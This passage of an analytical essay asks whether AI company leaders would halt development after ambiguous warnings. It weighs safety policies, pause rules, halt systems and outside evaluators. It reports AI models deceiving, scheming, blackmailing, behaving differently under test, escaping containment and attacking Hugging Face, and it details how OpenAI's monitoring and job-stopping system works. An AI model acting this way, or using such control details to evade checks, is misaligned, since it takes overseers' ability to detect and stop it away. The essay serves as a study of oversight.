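Intel was in some ways more like today's AI companies than NASA or TEPCO was. It was not quite 17 years old, people who had been there from the first day still ran it, its leaders understood the technology, and it prided itself on fierce internal argument. Yet those leaders took years to believe what their own staff and customers told them. Intel lost money because of the delay but recovered, while an AI company might not have three years to change course.

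### Where AI companies differ from NASA and Boeing

AI leaders expect danger and say so in public. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) calls it a warning about AI's imminent risks. Amodei rejects the view that misalignment is inevitable but calls it a real risk with a measurable probability. By contrast, NASA's managers believed the shuttle was safe to fly. A leader who starts with a higher estimate of danger should need fewer warning signs before stopping.

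A leader who expects danger in general may still disbelieve a particular warning, though. Amodei lists deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating among the behaviours researchers have already seen in AI systems. Someone familiar with these behaviours may see the next example as more of the same.

He also argues that much more drastic action, mainly by governments, would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". This standard is defensible for laws, which can backfire and which bind people who may be right to doubt the danger. He thinks companies should take voluntary measures without hesitation. But his standard puts the burden of proof for the most drastic measures on those who fear danger. If leaders applied it to costly decisions inside their own companies, their general pessimism would do little to make them stop.

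AI companies can also halt their work faster than most organizations. TEPCO would have needed about four years to build its sea wall, and NASA could not undo Columbia's launch. OpenAI can cut off a model's output in seconds, but this helps only if somebody decides to do it.

Because AI companies are young, they have had less time than NASA to get used to anomalies, but also less time to learn what counts as one. Barkett and colleagues observe that older industries built up safety standards over decades, often after accidents, and that without such standards, whatever companies currently do becomes the norm. The shuttle's engineers could look up the original rule, which allowed no damage to the seals, but AI companies have no equivalent rule for how often a model may try to leave its sandbox.

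AI development is also much faster. More than four years passed between the first damaged seal and the loss of Challenger, but only about two months passed between the first messages on the agents' message board and the break-in at Hugging Face. In January, Amodei thought AI might be one or two years from building its own successors without human help. If he is right, leaders will have even less time to connect one warning with the next.

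Perhaps the most important difference is that an AI model, unlike a rubber seal, may behave differently when it is being tested. Amodei writes that a problem could arise in training and stay hidden during tests, since models are known to behave differently in different circumstances. In the earlier example, a clean test after one alarm lowered the probability of danger from 2.9% to 1.3%. If dangerous models often recognized the test, and so passed it 80% of the time instead of 40%, the probability would fall only to 2.6%.

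The third premise is therefore only partly true. AI companies differ from NASA and Boeing in important ways, but several of the differences make it harder to respond well to a warning. The forecast depends on AI companies being no better placed than the older organizations. They look worse placed on standards, speed and testing, but they have the advantage in awareness and can stop more quickly.

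### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

There is also direct evidence against the fourth premise, because an AI company has acted on an ambiguous warning before any harm occurred. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, without knowing whether the new model needed them.

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers said it behaved unlike any model they had examined. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company "could not rule out" that the model needed the extra protection, and that determining this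 takes longer as models approach a threshold.

After releasing its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model more strictly even if tests had not yet shown a need. It wanted to be ready in time and to start finding the faults in its safeguards. *Activating ASL3 Protections* also describes a rule in Anthropic's policy at the time, which required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. The policy therefore already placed the burden of proof on showing safety when the ambiguous results came in.

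Some of the safeguards were classifiers, separate AI models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Other safeguards protected the model's weights from theft through more than 100 security controls. One of these limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so that stealing files as large as the weights would take a long time. The company kept the option of removing the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

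This was only a modest change of course, since Anthropic limited what the model would do but still sold it. In 2025 the company expected the classifiers to need only "moderate" extra computing. Amodei later put their cost at close to 5% of the total cost of running some models, enough to reduce profits. Classifiers also block some legitimate questions, so Anthropic let vetted organizations apply for exemptions. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published around the launch, stressed that such policies were still voluntary in the United States.

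Hindsight may already be changing how people remember the decision. In his 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that measurements from mid-2025 suggested models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas, and that this led Anthropic to decide that Opus 4 needed the safeguards. In May 2025, the company had said it did not know whether Opus 4 needed them. Better measurements may have arrived later, but Amodei's account makes the decision look more obvious than it was.

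### Do cheap precautions predict costly ones?

Suppose running a model costs $2 billion a year, and classifiers add 5%, or $100 million. If the classifiers would prevent a $20 billion loss should the model prove dangerous, they are worth the money once the chance of danger exceeds 0.5%. Keeping the model off the market might cost $6 billion. If that prevented the same loss, it would be worthwhile only once the chance of danger exceeded 30%. Leaders who put the chance at 5% would pay for the classifiers and release the model, and both decisions would be correct on these figures.

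So Anthropic's decision in 2025 is a poor guide to whether it would give up a valuable model. Leaders far less willing to accept a large loss could have made the same choice. OpenAI also gave up little when it quickly withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, so that decision is a poor guide too.

Even so, the decision counts against some explanations of why companies fail to act on warnings, at least warnings about biological weapons. Anthropic's staff noticed the warning, it reached people with authority, and they took it seriously enough to spend money and annoy some customers. Warnings of misalignment may be different, because a company has less idea what to look for and which safeguard would help.

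Taking easy precautions could also make companies more or less likely to take harder ones. Staff who have practised applying safeguards can do it faster next time, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for starting early. But a company with good safeguards can cite them as a reason not to stop, as Anthropic did in August 2026. How sound that argument was depends on how well the safeguards worked.

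Decisions that required a moderate sacrifice, such as the short pauses that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026, are more informative. Those pauses make another short pause easier to predict, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a company would halt for a year.

Intel's example doesn't fill that gap, because Intel dropped a product that was losing money and had a better one ready. A closer parallel to a long halt in frontier AI would have been Intel giving up microprocessors, the business it was relying on to survive.

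## Measures meant to make leaders stop in time

No frontier developer has ordered a long and costly halt, so nobody knows from experience what would make its leaders order one. Companies and their critics have proposed or adopted several measures to make stopping more likely, each aimed at a different failure. Some bind only staff, so they don't constrain a chief executive who has heard the warning and wants to continue.

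### Promises to stop at a threshold

Leaders may judge better what should make them stop if they decide before they have a valuable model in front of them, when there is no test result to explain away. A promise to stop at a set threshold is therefore meant to counter escalation of commitment and the gradual loosening of standards, and at least in principle it binds the leaders themselves.

Such a promise could work by changing the stopping rule, p > C/L. Let B be what leaders would lose by breaking the promise, such as the trust of staff and customers. Their expected loss from carrying on is then p × L + B, and they stop when that exceeds C. Suppose stopping costs $2 billion (C) and would avoid a loss of $20 billion (L) if the danger is real, and the leaders put the chance of danger at 5% (p). Without a promise they carry on, because their expected loss is $1 billion. If breaking a promise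 would cost them another $1.5 billion, their expected loss rises to $2.5 billion and they stop. The promise improves the decision if their 5% is too low, or if they have left harm to outsiders out of L.

But the people who wrote the promise can usually rewrite it. If they do so before any model reaches the threshold, they might lose only $0.5 billion, which makes carrying on the cheaper choice again.

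Anthropic made a promise of this kind in September 2023 in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of capability to required safeguards. The policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

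Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The second reason was that governments had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND describes its highest standard for protecting a model's weights as "currently not possible".

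Anthropic could have kept the promise despite ambiguous results by continuing to apply stronger safeguards in doubtful cases, as it did with Claude Opus 4. But it complained that doubtful results would not persuade anyone else to act, so its argument rests mainly on what rivals would do. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's warning that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member did not want the company to bind itself in advance.

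A promise to pause is useful only when pausing is inconvenient, because that is when a company is likely to want to be released from it. Anthropic withdrew this promise before that moment came. In the company's defence, it did so openly. It also rejected an easier option, which was to keep the promise and define the higher levels so loosely that it could always comply.

The promise had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build better filters against questions about weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share. But these conditions can include exceptions. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI reserved the right to change its requirements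 if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it said it would still be more protective than the rival.

The best evidence that a threshold can delay work comes from August 2026. After OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, it required the strictest security for all work on Astra. It kept a significant number of training and evaluation jobs paused until staff could move them to safer systems. The Hugging Face breach had happened only weeks earlier, so the threshold may not have been the only reason for these measures.

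### The critics' reply

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, in which the signatories say that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the Center's supporting charges that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

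The word "quietly" is unfair to the February change, because Anthropic announced it in a long public post about what had gone wrong with the old policy. The statement also contains no direct answer to the argument that if one company paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, came closer to answering it when he spoke of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". If Anthropic is wrong to think itself more careful than its rivals, the world loses little when it falls behind them, and its main reason for dropping the promise fails. The signatories would not agree on what to do instead, since some of them want AI built as fast as possible and presumably don't regret that Anthropic dropped the promise.

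Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They also report that Anthropic raised a record sum of over $81 billion in the share sale, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. So B seems to have been small as far as investors were concerned, although nobody can know what the shares would have fetched if the promise had still stood. Staff may have minded more. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now consider every such promise worthless. If that view spreads, people will trust the next company that makes such a promise less, and it will have less to lose by breaking it.

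### Giving the judgment to someone else

People who began a project may judge it too kindly, so some organizations pass later decisions to others. In *Banking on commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied a bank that did this with commercial loans. Monitoring the lending officers more closely and replacing them both reduced escalation of commitment. Because the loans were real, the result is more persuasive than one from a classroom experiment.

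But the bank's remedy led some officers to resist downgrading a borrower when a worse rating could trigger the intervention. The bank still relied on information from the officers to decide when they needed supervising.

A threshold that triggers a stop gives staff at an AI company the same kind of reason to find that a model hasn't crossed it. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, because test procedures that each sound careful can differ widely in how often they detect a crossing. Suppose a model is over the threshold, and each run of the test independently has an 80% chance of showing this. If staff distrust unwelcome results and report a crossing only when three out of three runs show one, they will detect it 51% of the time. If they instead distrust welcome results and report a crossing when any of the three runs shows one, they will detect it 99% of the time.

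It is unclear whether the consequences of crossing a threshold have influenced testers' conclusions at AI companies. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold, and OpenAI found that Astra had crossed one, but neither case shows what the testers would have concluded if nothing had depended on the answer. A company could find out by having a second group score the same tests without knowing the threshold.

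A company could also attach moderate safeguards to several small thresholds, instead of a full stop to a single large one, so that staff have less to fear from crossing a threshold. Counting a threshold as crossed whenever staff cannot rule it out also helps, because they then gain nothing from an inconclusive test.

*Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment* notes that outside oversight and divided responsibility, the usual remedies for escalation, take substantial resources and have other adverse effects. At AI companies, divided responsibility also tends not to extend to the top leaders, who may need it most. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, and the executives who can reject them include founders. For someone other than a founder to make the final judgment, a board would have to make the decision itself or appoint a new chief executive.

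### Pausing unless the alarm is false

Under a rule OpenAI introduced in August, staff should pause after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule is meant to counter disbelief in warnings. The monitoring behind it covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol use tools. For Astra, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all tool use.

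For a single job, the arithmetic strongly favours such a rule. If a pause wastes $100,000 of computing and might avert a loss of $1 billion, it is worth making even if the chance of danger is only 0.01%, so the rule would be right even if 99% of the alarms were false. Frequent false alarms could still lead staff to apply it less carefully. Engineers who have cleared fifty alarms in a row will probably find the next one easier to clear, and when a deadline is near they have the same reason as the loan officers to call weak evidence conclusive. OpenAI could watch for this by having someone else recheck a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed.

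The escape of 20 September is the only occasion with published timings. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and someone had to stop the run by hand hours later. But OpenAI's wider pause afterwards went well beyond what the rule required.

OpenAI's central halt system, Control Room, addresses the mechanical part of that failure. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that a monitor or a person can mark a job as stopped. When the job next requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The check can lag by up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects every such request until the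 service is back.

A job therefore needs a working permission to continue, so the system itself puts the burden of proof on continuing. OpenAI has also removed some of the human judgment from the decision to stop. According to 日本時事新聞, it now trains its models offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

The rule and the switch apply to staff, and neither determines when work may resume. In September OpenAI said it would resume after validating its fixes and testing them further, which left the company to judge its own fixes. Requiring a safety case for each training run could put the burden of proof on top leaders as well. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September. Safety cases would restrain executives only if someone else had the power to reject them.

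### Outside evaluators inside the company

A company that tests its own models can miss a problem or play it down, and outsiders may hear about it only after harm has occurred. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

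OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements are too new for anyone to know whether they work. The closest evidence is METR's short investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which outsiders corrected OpenAI's first account of what the agents were trying to do. But they did so after the damage was done, and within a period that OpenAI had chosen. Evaluators who are present all year could notice an odd pattern while there is still time to act, if it falls within their scope. Even then, if events moved as fast as they did before the Hugging Face attack, delaying publication by a few weeks could use up much of the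 recovery window.

Comparing the evaluators to bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can give a bank orders, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and can embarrass the company but not stop a training run. They also depend on employees who are willing to talk. After OpenAI's disputed dismissal of Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's contact there, employees may say less to an assessor unless their company states clearly what they may share.

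Anthropic's policy also has outside experts review its Risk Reports in some circumstances, with little or nothing hidden from them. Such a review examines the company's reasoning and decisions as well as its models, so it comes closer to judging the leaders. It can make it harder for leaders to say they did not know about warning signs, but they still decide whether to change course.

### Arranged disagreement and imagined failure

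Leaders can build disagreement into their meetings to try to expose assumptions that everyone shares. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the favoured plan. In dialectical inquiry, a second group builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups using each method with groups that simply sought consensus. Groups that used either method produced better recommendations and assumptions, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together. An executive team may therefore abandon these methods because they are unpleasant, even if they work.

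It also seems to matter whether the critic sincerely disagrees. In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, a sincere dissenter improved people's thinking more than someone assigned to play devil's advocate. Hearing an assigned advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. AI companies employ plenty of sincere dissenters, and would probably gain more by keeping them involved in decisions than by appointing a devil's advocate.

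In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in 2007, citing research from 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. He wrote that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. But the researchers found that people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain. They did not establish that the extra reasons were correct.

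Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010 by asking 178 people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than the other methods, such as listing pros and cons. Lower confidence helps only if people were overconfident, as leaders attached to a project may well be.

No participant in these experiments was asked to give up a valuable project. The methods can reach top leaders if they take part themselves, but nobody has to act on the concerns raised. Thiokol's managers overruled engineers who argued hard against launching Challenger. A premortem would be more useful if the leadership team ended it by writing down which results would make the team stop, and gave the list to the board.

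### Agreements and regulators

Under all the measures so far, each company still competes with the others and decides on its own whether to pause. In the two-company example, a company that expects its rival to continue loses by pausing, no matter how well its leaders understand the danger. Only an agreement among companies, or a rule that covers them all, changes this incentive.

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a way for AI developers to pause together. Under their scheme, when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, its developer stops training and releasing it. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models. All of them restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. They resume only after someone has analysed the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

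Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire a single auditor to test everyone's models, or be legally required to pause. The auditor would also help with the loan officers' problem, because the people who lose when a threshold is crossed would no longer decide whether it had been crossed. A company that reported a dangerous result would lose less ground than if it paused alone, since its rivals would have to pause too. Companies can make pauses less disruptive by lining up other work for idle computers and by not promising release dates.

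The scheme has practical gaps. Alaga and Schuett don't specify how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause, and Anthropic's thresholds later failed over the same question. Developers also cannot restrict access to a model once people have downloaded its weights. Competition law is another obstacle, and the September 2026 lawsuit over the companies' calls to slow down shows that the concern was realistic. Having an independent third party notify the companies might reduce this legal risk.

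OpenAI's leaders have moved towards something similar. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a fuller plan, in which developers would agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities and would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should lie or what would count as passing the check, and companies with different models will have different interests in how those details are settled.

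Laws bind executives more firmly than agreements do, but existing laws require less. As Anthropic notes, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Publication makes it harder for developers to abandon a promise unnoticed, but they still write much of the standard they will be judged by.

A regulator with the power to order a stop could reach top leaders directly. It would also take away their excuse that a rival would carry on, at least if that rival was within its jurisdiction. But the power is not enough by itself. The Federal Aviation Administration could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash, but it waited for stronger evidence. If a law required developers to show that a model was safe enough before they continued, an AI regulator could stop the work without first proving that it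 was dangerous.
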